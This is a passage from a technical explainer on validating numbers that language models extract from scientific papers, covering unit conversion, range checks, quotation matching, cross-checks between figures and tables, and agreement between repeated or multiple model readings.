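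The `missing_reason` field records whether a value is missing because the paper doesn't report it or because it is illegible. The schema can allow two forms of record, one with a number and its location and the other with only a reason, so that no record can leave both the number and the reason empty. The model may still choose the wrong form, as Usman's results show.

The order of the fields may also matter. OpenAI and Google both say that their models write fields in the order of the schema. If `location` and `as_printed` come before `number`, the model writes the source and the exact characters before it writes the number. That should help, but it needs testing.

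### Why code should do the conversion

A conversion has one right answer once the number, unit and quantity are known. Code gives that answer every time, whereas a model may convert one value and forget the next. *From unstructured to structured* recommends libraries such as pint, which works in the programming language Python:

```
x = ureg.Quantity(0.319, "nm")
x.to("angstrom")    # gives 3.19 angstrom
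x.to("second")      # gives an error
```

The library needs to recognise the unit, but papers use many forms of the same unit. A standard vocabulary gives each unit one name. The Unified Code for Units of Measure (UCUM) assigns every unit a short code and distinguishes capital letters from small ones, so "MPa" is a megapascal and "mPa" is a millipascal, which is a billion times smaller. QUDT (Quantities, Units, Dimensions and Types) also links each unit to its conversion factor and the kinds of quantity it can measure. If code can't match a printed unit to the vocabulary, it should flag the record and leave the number unconverted.

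The `quantity_kind` field is necessary even for simple conversions. A temperature of 10 °C is 283.15 K, but a temperature *rise* of 10 °C is a rise of 10 K.

The second conversion in the example fails dimensional analysis because the two units have different dimensions. A unit's dimensions are powers of basic quantities such as length, mass and time. A nanometre has the dimension of length, and a metre per second has the dimensions of length divided by time. Code can convert one unit to another only if their dimensions match.

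| Mistake | Caught? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A length recorded in seconds | Yes | Length and time differ |
| Milligrams per litre in a field for moles per litre | Yes | Mass and amount of substance differ |
| 0.319 nm recorded as 0.319 Å | No | Both units measure length |
| A Burgers vector recorded as a lattice constant | No | Both are lengths |
| A strength in MPa labelled GPa | No | Both units measure pressure |
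| A standard error recorded as a standard deviation | No | Both have the same unit |
| A percentage by mass recorded as a percentage of atoms | No | Neither has a dimension |

A dimension check works only if the record contains the unit from the paper. In one crystal database, an electric field of 5 kV/cm was recorded as a temperature of 5 K. A dimension check would have caught the error if the record had kept "kV/cm", because that unit can't be converted to kelvins. If the schema had allowed only "K" as the unit, the record would have passed.

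Dimensional analysis alone would therefore miss the 0.319 Å error, but the new record could prevent it. If the model copies "0.319" and "nm", code converts the value to 3.19 Å. If the model mistakenly records the printed unit as "Å", the dimensions still match, and a range check is the next chance to catch the error.

### How much a range check can catch

Suppose all the true values of a quantity lie between a lower limit L and an upper limit U, and an error multiplies a true value x by k, where k is greater than 1. The check catches the error if kx is greater than U. The hardest case is the smallest true value, L, because it has the most room to grow before it passes the upper limit. The check catches the error for *every* true value only if kL > U, which means

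k > U/L

An error that divides by k leads to the same condition. The hardest error to detect is in the largest value, U, because U/k falls below L only if k is greater than U/L. In dex, the error has to be larger than the width of the range.

For most as-cast BCC alloys, the lattice constant lies between 2.8 and 3.5 Å. The ratio of the upper bound to the lower, U/L, is 3.5/2.8 = 1.25, or about 0.1 dex, so the range check catches any error of more than 25% among these alloys.

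If a quantity's plausible range runs from 1 to 10,000 in some unit, the upper limit is 10,000 times the lower, so a range check can miss even a 1,000-fold error. For example, a true value of 5 would become 5,000, which is still inside the range.

The check can still catch some of these errors. An error that multiplies by k takes a value past the upper limit if the value was above U/k. If the true values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the share of errors caught is log k / log(U/L), up to a maximum of 100%:

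| Error | Range of 2.8 to 3.5 | Range of 1 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times too large | 43% | 1% |
| 2 times too large | 100% | 8% |
| 10 times too large | 100% | 25% |
| 1,000 times too large | 100% | 75% |

Range checks catch more errors when different materials and quantities have separate ranges. A single range of 2.8 to 11.5 Å for alloys and the particles inside them would catch a missed factor of ten in an alloy's lattice constant. But it would accept 10.9 Å for an alloy, a value that belonged to chromium carbide, while a range for BCC alloys alone would reject it.

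Even a narrow range accepts wrong values that fall inside it. In the example table with merged headings, the Burgers vectors of alloys A and B were 0.276 and 0.281 nm. If a model recorded them as lattice constants, the check would reject 2.76 Å but accept 2.81 Å. It would also accept the invented value of 3.21 Å, the neighbouring alloy's 3.24 Å and the misread 3.15 Å, because all three are normal values for such an alloy.

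A plausible range has to apply to one unit, so code should convert the value to that unit before checking it. OpenAI's guide has an example schema for weather data that allows temperatures from −130 to 130 in either Fahrenheit or Celsius. A reading of 100 °F would pass even if the model mislabelled it as 100 °C.

Range checks don't make a weak extraction system accurate. SciEx, which Li and colleagues built and tested on virus papers, combines a schema with checks on numerical ranges and compatible units. Its precision with Gemini 2.5 Flash was still 0.17 to 0.28, partly because it often omitted or mismatched experimental conditions.

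### Flag unusual values instead of deleting them

Range checks could throw away discoveries. Researchers often build a database to find materials with exceptional properties, and those are the materials most likely to fall outside the usual range. If a program deletes them, a machine-learning model trained on the rest will learn not to predict such properties.

Code should therefore keep the value and add a flag. Suppose a database of 10,000 values contains 200 unit errors and 20 discoveries outside the expected range. Deleting all 220 would remove the errors but lose the discoveries. If the code flags them instead, a person can correct the errors and keep the discoveries by checking 220 values rather than 10,000. Checking may take even less work because unit errors often come in groups, as they did in the alloy study.

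*From Papers to Property Tables* (2026) describes a pipeline of this kind for collecting data on spall strength, the tension at which a material breaks apart inside after a shock. After extracting the values, the pipeline converts their units, checks whether they are physically plausible and consistent with one another, and flags problems for follow-up.

Even an impossible value such as 0.319 Å deserves a flag, because the digits may be right and only the unit wrong.

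For the same reason, the range should not be part of the schema that the decoder enforces. Suppose the schema sets a maximum of 3.5 Å and a paper reports an unusual alloy at 3.62 Å. After the model writes "3.", the decoder blocks the 6, and the model has to choose another digit. The database might then contain 3.2 Å, which is wrong but looks normal and carries no flag. Sending 3.62 back to the model with a message that the maximum is 3.5 could have the same result. A person who receives the flagged record can use `location` to find the cell and confirm that it contains 3.62.

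## Checking values against the text and the source data

The invented 3.21 Å for alloy A passes a range check, so finding the error requires comparing the record with the paper. Papers often give the same result more than once. Alloy A's lattice constant is in a table and a plot, and it may also be in the abstract or in a spreadsheet the researchers deposited. Code can search those places for the value, recalculate numbers that depend on it, or draw it on top of the original plot.

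### Searching for a quoted passage

The simplest check is to have the model copy, word for word, the passage that each value came from, then use ordinary code to search the paper for that passage. *Paper2Data* (2026) describes a pipeline that does this for information about urban datasets. The pipeline looks for each passage by exact or approximate matching, compares it with the extracted information, and drops any field that fails either step.

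The search catches many invented values, because the model also has to invent a passage to support them, and that passage isn't in the paper. If the model supplies "0.321 nm" as the source of 3.21 Å, the search doesn't find it. But alloy B's "0.324 nm" passes, because it is in the table. The unit error can pass too, since a search for "0.319" succeeds whether the recorded unit is nanometres or ångströms. For a table, the model should quote the row label, the column heading and the cell, so that the quotation includes the material and the unit.

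Text from a PDF rarely matches a quotation character for character, so most checks allow some differences. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept three kinds of match in *Verifiable by Construction*. In an exact match every character is the same, a normalized match may differ in capitals, symbols or formatting, and an elided match may have an ellipsis in the middle. An ellipsis can attach a value to the wrong material. A model could shorten "The lattice constants of alloys A and B were 0.319 nm and 0.324 nm" to "The lattice constants of alloys A … 0.324 nm", which gives B's value as A's, and the check would accept it.

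Approximate matching is riskier still. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) counts a passage as genuine if its similarity to the source exceeds a threshold of 70%, 75% or 80%. Suppose a paper states that "alloy A has a lattice constant of 0.319 nm" and the model's quotation has 0.452 instead. Only three of the 42 characters differ, so the similarity is about 93% and the quotation passes all three thresholds. It would be safer to match the words approximately but require the digits, signs and units to be identical.

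A word-for-word quotation may still not support everything in the record. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had 14 models answer 222 questions from four medical guidelines and attach a quotation to each claim. Claude Opus 5 gave genuine quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims, compared with 75.6% for GPT-5.4. In one answer, Opus recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but its quotation gave the dose and no starting date. When another model searched the guideline sections that Opus had received, the share of Opus's claims with full support rose to 85.1%, so Opus had mostly quoted too little rather than made things up.

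A data record also contains several claims. The passage "0.319 nm" supports the value and the unit, but not the alloy, the phase or the heat treatment.

*TASCopilot* (Jacobson, Purohit and colleagues, 2026) is an assistant for neutron-scattering experiments. It records whether it found each quotation in the cited passage, elsewhere in the paper, only approximately, or not at all. Jacobson and colleagues warn that a genuine quotation may still end up in the wrong field or with the wrong material. In a small pilot, a language model proposed 43 facts from two papers, with a source passage for each, and a human reviewer marked only 11 as correct.

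Quotations are also little help in checking empty fields, because a paper seldom states what it leaves out. *A General Pipeline for Digesting Scientific Literature* (2026) checked ten records and confirmed 40 values from passages that a model had located. It also had to confirm that 59 fields were rightly empty, which requires looking through the whole paper.

### Asking the model again

*Extracting Accurate Materials Data from Research Papers with Conversational Language Models* (Polak and Morgan, 2023) describes ChatExtract, an older method in which the model checks its own answers against the text. The program first has the model check each sentence of a paper for the wanted property. If a sentence contains it, the program gives the model that sentence again, with the preceding sentence and the paper's title. When there are several values, the model puts them in a table, and the program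 asks a yes-or-no question about each entry, adding that the table may contain mistakes. If the model answers "no", the program discards the data.

The test used bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists compression. The test set had 100 sentences containing 179 bulk modulus values, and 1,912 sentences that contained numbers but no bulk modulus. GPT-4's precision was 90.8% with the follow-up questions and 42.7% without them. Nearly all of that difference came from the sentences with no bulk modulus, since leaving out the questions lowered precision only slightly on the sentences that reported one.

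The questions therefore stopped GPT-4 from reporting data from text that contained none, but did little to correct the values it took from the right sentences. They can also fail to catch unit errors. In the alloy study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet confirmed its own incorrect value of 0.319 Å.

### The same quantity written differently

Code that compares two parts of a paper must treat 0.319 nm and 3.19 Å as equal. Rounding makes this harder. *TableTale* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool that links sentences to tables, gives an example from a paper about language models. The text gives one model's size as 1.6T (1.6 trillion) parameters, while the table gives 1.57E+12 (1.57 trillion), so the two agree only after rounding.

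A check can allow for rounding by treating a printed number as a range that extends half a unit of its last digit in each direction. Then 1.6T covers 1.55 to 1.65 trillion, which includes 1.57 trillion, and 0.319 nm covers 3.185 to 3.195 Å, which includes 3.19 Å. A fixed tolerance of 1% would reject the first pair, because 1.6 is 1.9% larger than 1.57. But the range is wide when the rounding is coarse. If the abstract gives alloy A's lattice constant as 0.32 nm, the range is 3.15 to 3.25 Å, so alloy B's 3.24 Å and the invented 3.21 Å also pass.

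Language models that check facts can mistake a change of unit for an error. In *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, Zhang (2026) trained ModernBERT, a small text classifier, to compare a summary with a sentence from a paper and classify the summary as correct or as containing one of four kinds of error, such as a wrong unit or scale. Its average F1 on 1,500 examples was 0.899. Zhang then rewrote the quantities in correct summaries in equivalent forms, for example changing 95 °C to 368.15 K. The model accepted only 36.5% of the 181 rewritten summaries and labelled most of the others as errors of scale.

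Adding such rewritten pairs to the training data raised accuracy on this test to 98.2%, while F1 on the original examples barely changed, at 0.902. DeepSeek V4-Flash, a general model without the special training, scored 83.4%.

The improvement is real but narrower than it looks. The same rules produced the extra training data and the test, so the model may do worse on conversions that the rules don't cover. Every summary in the test was also correct, so a model that accepted *any* change of unit would score 100%. The trained model's F1 for errors of scale stayed at about 0.90, so it was not accepting everything. But Zhang's example of such an error, 92% changed to 9.2%, keeps the same unit, so that score may not show whether the model catches wrong conversions. A harder test would pair each correct conversion with a wrong one, such as 0.319 nm changed to 31.9 Å.

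If the record has separate fields for the number and the printed unit, code can convert both values and compare them without a language model. Free text is harder to check. Zhang also built a rule-based checker with a unit-conversion library, but it scored only 48.1% on the rewritten summaries, probably because a program has to find the right numbers and units in a sentence before it can convert them.

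### Comparing a plot with the text or a table

Tables and charts in the same paper often describe the same data. *Metadata Extraction from Tables and Charts in Scientific Publications*, a review of 68 studies by Cedeño, Garijo and Corcho, found that methods for extracting one rarely use the other. A pipeline could therefore copy 0.319 nm from the table, read 0.315 nm from the plot, and store both without detecting the conflict.

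Whether a comparison catches this misreading of 0.004 nm depends on the tolerance. The plot's axis runs from 0.310 to 0.330 nm. A tolerance of 5% around 0.319 nm covers the whole axis and more, from 0.303 to 0.335 nm, so every possible reading would pass. It makes more sense to set the tolerance as a share of the axis's length. The misreading is 20% of that length, so a tolerance of 5%, or 0.001 nm, would catch it and still leave room for rounding in the table.

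Comparing a value in a table with the same value in a plot can catch a misread data point, a misread axis tick, or a unit error in one of the two places, but not a unit error in both. If the table and the plot both give 0.319 nm and the model labels both values as ångströms, they agree but are ten times too small.

The two readings also need to be independent. A model given both the table and the plot can copy the table's number as its reading of the plot, and the two values will then agree even if the plot shows a different one. The model that reads the plot should get only the figure and its caption.

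Comparisons with the text can also reject correct readings, because a sentence may give the average of several samples, or the value after annealing when the plot shows the as-cast metal. Text checks in the dark-matter project rejected some of the curves the pipeline had traced, so a reading that doesn't match the text should be flagged rather than deleted.

### Recomputing totals, percentages and intervals

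Some numbers in a paper have to agree arithmetically, and code can test whether the extracted ones still do. If a trial has groups of 48 and 52 people, the total should be 100. If 12 of the 48 had a stroke, the paper should report 25%. A model that recorded 21 strokes would fail this test, because 21 out of 48 is 44%. But if 13 of the 52 people in the other group also had a stroke, that is 25% too, and a model that took both the stroke count and the group size from the wrong group would pass. The test is also weaker for large groups, because in a group of 1,000, any count from 245 to 254 rounds to 25%.

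A confidence interval can expose a standard error (SE) recorded as a standard deviation (SD), the mistake that can multiply a study's weight by 25. The 95% interval for a mean extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so

SE = (upper limit − lower limit) / 3.92

A group of 25 people with a mean of 52 and an SD of 10 has an SE of 2 and a 95% confidence interval of about 48.1 to 55.9. If the model records the SE of 2 as the SD, code calculates an SE of 2/√25 = 0.4 and an interval of 51.2 to 52.8, which doesn't match the reported interval. This check would miss a unit error that divided the mean, the SD and both limits by ten, because the values would still be consistent with one another.

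The formula depends on the kind of result. Intervals for odds ratios are usually symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the estimate should be close to the square root of the product of the limits. Xu, Yu and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 0.9 with an interval from 0.3 to 2.5. The square root of 0.3 × 2.5 is 0.87, which rounds to 0.9. A check based on the midpoint of the limits, 1.4, would have rejected these correct numbers.

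Papers don't always state which method the researchers used to calculate a confidence interval. *Extracting standard error from the 95% confidence interval of a survival* (Ello, Lübbeke and Combescure, 2026) examines this problem for the share of patients who survive to a given time. Suppose the share is 0.90 and the study carries as much information as 30 patients followed to the end. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30) = 0.055. The commonly used complementary log-log transformation gives an interval from 0.721 to 0.967. Dividing the width of that interval by 3.92 gives a standard error of 0.063, which is about 15% too large even if every number was copied correctly from the paper.

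To identify the method, Ello and colleagues apply each of five common transformations *g* to the estimate S and to the lower and upper limits L and U. They keep the one for which this ratio is closest to 1:

(g(U) − g(S)) / (g(S) − g(L))

With the right transformation, the limits are equally far from the estimate. This check usually worked when the paper gave three decimal places, but less well with fewer. In simulated meta-analyses of studies with 30 patients each, assuming the wrong method changed the standard error of the pooled result by up to 20%.

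### Redrawing the extracted points

Code can help check a value read from a plot by reversing the interpolation to recover a position and drawing a point there on the original figure. The misread 0.315 nm then appears visibly below alloy A's point. The overlay also shows skipped points and any extracted curve that is smoother than the original.

Drawing an extracted value back onto the figure doesn't expose a calibration mistake if the code uses the same calibration in both directions. A model that reads the 0.310 tick as 0.300 gets 0.3135 nm for alloy A. When the code uses the same wrong tick value to convert 0.3135 nm back into a position, it draws the mark exactly on the original point.

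PlotExtract, which Polak and Morgan later developed for plots, avoids this by drawing a new plot with its own axes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracts the data and writes code to redraw the plot. The model then receives both images in a new conversation and answers "yes" or "no" to whether they show the same or almost the same data. Since this comparison includes the axis ranges, it could catch the misread tick.

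Polak and Morgan tested the method on 150 plots, including 16 that a person couldn't digitize. It rejected all 16, along with about 18 of the 134 readable plots. They argue that rejecting a good plot does little harm, because the data are already there for a person to review.

A yes-or-no comparison can still miss small errors. When the points in a plot had horizontal positions of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.1, 5 and 6, the model often reported the 4.1 as 4 because that fitted the pattern. On an axis 600 pixels long, the redrawn point would be 10 pixels out of place, and the two plots would look almost the same. Code that measures the distance between each redrawn mark and the nearest original one should catch more of these errors.

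### Reading coordinates from vector figures

A vector figure contains the coordinates of its marks, so code can read them directly instead of estimating positions from pixels. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, built a program that does this without a language model. Plotting software places a value v at the coordinate

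u = av + b

where a and b depend on the axis. (For a logarithmic axis, log v replaces v.) The program reads u from the file, estimates a and b from the ticks and their labels, and calculates v = (u − b)/a.

Sun and Xiao prove that the error in v is at most about

Δ / (2|a|) + ε(|v| + |b/a|)

The first term comes from rounding in the file, where Δ is the smallest step between stored coordinates. This term is usually tiny. For example, the plotting library Matplotlib stores marker positions in a PDF to ten decimal places and line corners to six. The second term comes from the calibration, whose relative error is ε. It is larger because a tick label such as "0.5" may be rounded, and it limits most results to three or four significant figures.

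On the alloy plot, an error of 0.1% of the axis would be only 0.00002 nm, a fiftieth of one unit in the last digit of the printed table. In a test on figures with deposited data, the median relative error was about 0.09%.

Sun and Xiao also recovered 115 points from a figure in the 2022 Chinchilla paper, which examined how large a language model should be for a given amount of computing power. The Chinchilla researchers had not released those points as a table. An earlier reanalysis had argued that the paper's confidence interval for one exponent was far too narrow, and the Chinchilla researchers had acknowledged the problem. The recovered points gave an interval about 0.045 wide, compared with the published width of about 0.001, which confirmed the correction.

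The program verifies a result by redrawing the recovered data with the same plotting library and comparing the new drawing instructions with the original ones. The comparison covers markers, lines and ticks, but no text. Sun and Xiao treat a match as proof that the recovered values are the plotted data.

Redrawing a figure from the extracted values cannot fully verify them, because the scale of the data comes from the figure's text. Suppose the program misses a "×10³" printed at the end of an axis. Every recovered value is 1,000 times too small, but so are the axis limits, so the redrawn marks and ticks land in the same places as in the original. The program can detect a single misread tick label, because the ticks then no longer fit a straight line or a logarithmic curve, but a factor missing from all the labels leaves the fit perfect. It would also miss two swapped names in the legend.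 Vector extraction nearly eliminates position errors, but someone still has to check the labels and units.

It also requires a vector figure. For scans and other pixel images, the only way to avoid estimating positions is to find the plot's source data.

### The same questions from figures and from source tables

Zhang, Li and colleagues measured how much the source data help, using the figures and spreadsheets they had matched for PlotGround. They took 500 questions and removed any reference to panels, axes or tables, so that an agent could answer each one from either the figure or the spreadsheet. For example, a question about the point labelled CHAC1 in panel A now asked how much the activity of the gene CHAC1 changed in a particular experiment. They discarded questions whose answers were in the paper's text.

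Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5, answered all 500 questions three times. It always had the full text, and the other files varied:

| Files supplied with the text | Within 5% | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 90.0% | $0.41 | 139 seconds |
| Source tables | 97.4% | $0.11 | 51 seconds |
| Both | 98.2% | $0.12 | 51 seconds |

Using the tables gave 37 more correct answers than using the figures and cost 72% less. Among the answers within 5%, the median error was 0.001% with tables and 0.39% with figures. Adding the figures to the tables gave only four more correct answers, which could easily be due to chance.

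The design somewhat favours the tables because Zhang, Li and colleagues calculated the correct answers from them and kept only panels that an agent could reconstruct with simple operations. Source data that need a complicated analysis before they match the figure would be harder to use. Many papers have no such data. Of 37,635 biology preprints with supplementary files, only 10,540 (28%) included a spreadsheet or a similar table.

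When the agent had both source tables and figures, it opened a table for 492 of the 500 questions and a figure for only 20. That is sensible when the aim is a quick answer, but supplying both files doesn't produce a cross-check. A pipeline that needs a cross-check has to request the value from the table and the value from the figure separately.

### Papers that disagree with themselves

All these checks assume that a paper is consistent, but some aren't. People reviewing the questions for PlotGround found eight figures that didn't match their deposited data, and they couldn't find a mistake in the calculations that would explain the differences.

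In one figure, a bar showed the strength of the statistical evidence for a biological process as −log₁₀ of a p-value. The deposited p-value was 5.27 × 10⁻⁹, which gives 8.28, but the bar ended at about 7.7, which corresponds to a p-value nearly four times as large. Another figure showed survival curves for animals with different genes. The group that reached zero survival first in the figure was not the group that did so in the deposited records. Mislabelled curves could explain the difference, but the reviewers couldn't tell from the paper whether that was the cause.

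The figure and the data disagreed for eight of 1,205 candidate questions (0.7%), but this probably understates the true rate. The agent had already dropped questions where its own reading differed from the calculated answer by 15% or more, which would also have removed the worst contradictions.

GPT-5.6 Sol's reading agreed with the figure in all eight cases. A model could therefore help find such problems by reading figures and comparing the results with the deposited data. Carstensen similarly examined computer-drawn charts where several models' readings disagreed with the supposedly correct data. Eight had errors in the data or the drawing, such as columns that the chart didn't show.

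Most of the flags from such a search would be false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 figures contradict their data, and the model misreads one in eight of the rest by more than 5%, which is about GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate on PlotGround. The search would flag the 10 real contradictions along with about 124 misreadings. A person would still only have to examine about 134 figures instead of 1,000, and better models would shorten the list.

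The two values for the bar above conflict, but neither is an extraction error, because 7.7 is a correct reading of the figure and 8.28 is a correct calculation from the spreadsheet. Choosing the spreadsheet automatically would usually be reasonable, but the authors may have corrected the figure and deposited an old file. The database record should keep both values with their locations and mark them as conflicting, so that a user can leave the result out or ask the authors which one is right.

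## Repeated readings, second models and human review

A researcher can check a value against another part of the paper only if the paper gives the value twice. If it doesn't, they can compare readings by running the same model again, giving the page to a second model, or asking a person to read it. Agreement between readings suggests that the value is correct, because there are many possible wrong values and independent errors will seldom produce the same one.

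Different models can make the same error, though. If a table prints 0.319 nm and two models change the unit to Å without converting the number, they will agree on 0.319 Å. Half the models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave the same wrong tick value for one bar in a chart.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose two models each get 5% of values wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 5% × 5% = 0.25% of the values. If both return the same wrong number in half of those cases, they agree on a wrong number for 0.125% of all values. But if the second model repeats half of the first model's errors, they agree on a wrong number for 2.5% of all values, which is 20 times as many.

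| | Independent errors | Half of the errors repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed and right | 9,025 | 9,250 |
| Agreed and wrong | about 12 | 250 |
| Disagreed | about 963 | 500 |

(The last column assumes that when one model makes an error the other doesn't repeat, the other is right.)

The second pair of models disagrees about half as often as the first, but this doesn't show that it is more accurate. Two models can also agree because they tend to make the same mistakes.

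Real models seem closer to the second column. In the knee-surgery test by Vivekanantha and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro was also wrong on 15 of the 25 fields that GPT-5.2 got wrong, although the counts don't show whether the wrong answers were identical. The paper reports that at least one model was fully correct in 95.1% of the 384 fields, but the counts in its table add up to only 339 fields, or 88.3%.

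Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both missed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time in one collection of results and 60% in another. Random picks would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Half is therefore a reasonable guess for how often joint errors coincide on such questions. Coincidences should be rarer in data extraction, where there are far more possible wrong answers, but misreadings aren't random either, since any model can copy the neighbouring cell or leave a unit unconverted.

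The same study found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies. This makes it harder to find two models that are both accurate and likely to make different errors.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) offers one way to choose a second model. Tieman and Markou collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and used a compression program to measure how much structure each pair's texts shared. They then compared the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. Choosing a second model whose texts are very different from the first's, rather than very similar, might therefore halve the shared errors beyond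 chance, but it wouldn't eliminate them. The relationship between text similarity and shared errors was also fairly weak across all pairs.

Adding more models may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the answers right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including most of those the vote got wrong.

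### Reading the same chart up to 20 times

Running one model repeatedly catches errors that change from run to run. Berkane, Wang and Majumder, in *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, ran TinyChart, a small model built for charts, 20 times on each of 1,000 computer-drawn charts. For 99.4% of the charts, at least one run gave a different table, and for 49% the tables didn't even have the same number of rows and columns. Their method combines such tables as follows:

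1. The model extracts the table twice, and then again as often as needed.
2. A program matches rows and columns across the tables by the spelling of their labels. It drops labels that appear in fewer than 20% of the tables.
3. For each cell, the program takes the median of the values.
4. It stops once at least 95% of the cells have changed by no more than 1% in each of two updates in a row, or after 20 tables.

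Suppose five readings of alloy A's point give 3.15, 3.18, 3.19, 3.20 and 31.9 Å, the last because a unit was converted twice. The median is 3.19 Å, which is correct, while the mean is 8.92 Å. In the researchers' comparison, using means instead of medians removed nearly all of the benefit.

The method also estimates how uncertain each value is. It measures how far each reading is from the median, takes the median of those distances, and divides it by the value, so one extreme reading barely affects the estimate. Here the distances are 0.04, 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 28.71, so the uncertainty is 0.01/3.19, or 0.3%.

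The table shows RMS scores, which cover labels as well as numbers, for the 1,000 charts. These charts plot World Bank data without printing the values.

| Model | One reading | Combined readings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 52.9 | 56.2 |
| Seed 1.6 Flash | 35.1 | 43.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30.4 | 33.1 |
| TinyChart | 28.6 | 29.4 |
| DePlot | 23.1 | 24.6 |

The largest gain, for Seed 1.6 Flash, was 23% of its original score. But a single reading by Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.8 and cost $11.09 for all the charts, compared with $14.63 for Seed's combined readings, so a better model was much better value than more readings from a weak one. The researchers didn't combine readings from Gemini, so it isn't clear how much a strong model would gain. In *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository*, three readings barely helped.

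Repeating a reading doesn't help with a mistake the model makes every time. If all five readings miss the "nm", the median is 0.319 Å and the estimated uncertainty is zero. Berkane and colleagues warn about this. Their uncertainty estimate was only a rough guide even on average, since the correlation between a chart's uncertainty and its score was −0.37 at best.

### What variation between runs reveals

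Software usually picks each token with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature. Runs can still differ at temperature zero, even though the software then always picks the most probable token. On the World Bank charts, combining Llama's readings improved its score even at temperature zero.

In *Toward Autonomous Extraction and Building of Machine-Readable Molecular Models from Publications*, Fleckenstein, Rodin and colleagues (2026) extracted 114 force fields (sets of parameters for simulating molecules) from 21 papers. They ran each of five models three times. For some papers the three runs were practically identical, and for others one run was far worse than the rest. A researcher who tests a pipeline only once on a few papers could easily get an unusually good result.

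The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an average accuracy of 94.0%, but only 71% of its files were entirely correct, and a simulation needs every parameter to be right. Across all the files, about 96% of the parameters were right, and a force field had about 24 of them on average, so independent errors would have left only about 40% of files entirely correct, rather than 71%. The errors must have been concentrated in certain files, which matters when a person decides what to check.

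Variation can also be a sign that the paper doesn't report the value at all, because a model that makes up a number has no source text to keep its answers consistent. Gong, Bang and Shin (2026), in *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, cite a study in which repeated extractions matched 94.1% of the time in general but 77.2% when the information wasn't explicitly reported.

A quicker check is to ask the model how confident it is in each value. But the reply is also generated text, and a model that has overlooked a unit has no basis for reporting low confidence. The studies of repeated readings measured disagreement, not stated confidence, so confidence scores should be tested before anyone relies on them. If people check 200 values marked "high" and 200 marked "low" and find similar error rates, the scores are useless for deciding what to review.

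### Two models from 2024 and four from 2026

Gong and colleagues also report that using two models together reduced hallucinations from about 2.5% to 0.25%. The result comes from *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews*, which tested GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus on 22 publications about ten clinical trials. On the 17 publications held back for the final test, GPT-4 Turbo invented 2.3% of its answers and Claude invented 2.8%. The models agreed on 342 of 391 items, and 0.25% of the agreed answers, or about one, were invented.

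The second model helped to sort the answers but didn't stop the first from inventing any. Inventions were concentrated in the 49 items on which the models disagreed, where GPT-4 Turbo's invention rate was 27% and Claude's was 41%. Someone still has to resolve those disagreements. The agreed answers were 94% accurate, and nearly all of their errors were omissions, which a comparison can't reveal when both models miss the same thing.

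The researchers then showed each model the other's answer and asked it to reconsider. The models then agreed on 25 of the 49 items, but only 76% of these new agreements were right, and about 8% contained invented values. These items were harder to begin with, which explains some of the drop in accuracy. But agreement is also weaker evidence once the models have seen each other's answers, because their readings are no longer independent.

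A larger and newer study shows how much the value of agreement depends on the field. Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026), in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, reanalysed the answers from the test of four models on 91 brain-imaging papers described earlier, which covered 22 fields. The table shows how often the most common answer was right, first by exact match and then with equivalent wording allowed:

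| Models that agreed | Items | Exact match | Equivalent wording allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 910 | 85.8% | 95.3% |
| Three | 330 | 52.7% | 72.7% |
| Two, with the others different | 321 | 29.6% | 72.0% |

In another 88 items the models split two against two, and in 345 all four answers differed. In 96.2% of those 345, at least one answer matched the reference in meaning. Many of these disagreements were probably about wording, since the comparison treated two phrasings of the same fact as different answers. This is much less of a problem for numbers if code converts them to the same units before comparing them.

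When all four models agreed, their answer matched the reference exactly in 96.6% of cases for simple fields, 73.2% for moderately complex ones, and 38.1% for complex ones, though the last figure is based on only 21 items. Accepting every answer on which all four models agree would therefore be safe for some columns of a database but too risky for others.

Sanlier and colleagues estimate that accepting unanimous answers, quickly checking those with three votes and fully reviewing the rest would save 59% of the reviewers' effort. The estimate assumes that a quick check takes a fifth as much effort as a full review, but nobody timed the reviewers. About 5% of the accepted answers would be wrong in meaning. A stricter rule, accepting only unanimous answers for simple fields, would cover 26% of the items, with 3.4% failing to match exactly.

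The study didn't measure invented values, because the reference data had no fields designed to test whether a model would report missing information as missing.

### A critic that looks for misquoted values

A second model can act as a critic, checking the first model's work against the source instead of extracting the data again. Yang and colleagues used a critic in two ways to address referencing errors, the misquoted and omitted table values described earlier.

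The first was filtering, in which a model answered each question eight times and the critic kept the responses with the fewest referencing errors. Across all the questions about Wikipedia tables, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 77.6% to 79.7%. On the questions for which only some of the eight responses had a referencing error, filtering raised average accuracy from 64.6% to 70.4%. On those same questions, a majority vote without the critic did about as well (70.8%), and a vote among the filtered responses did best (73.5%).

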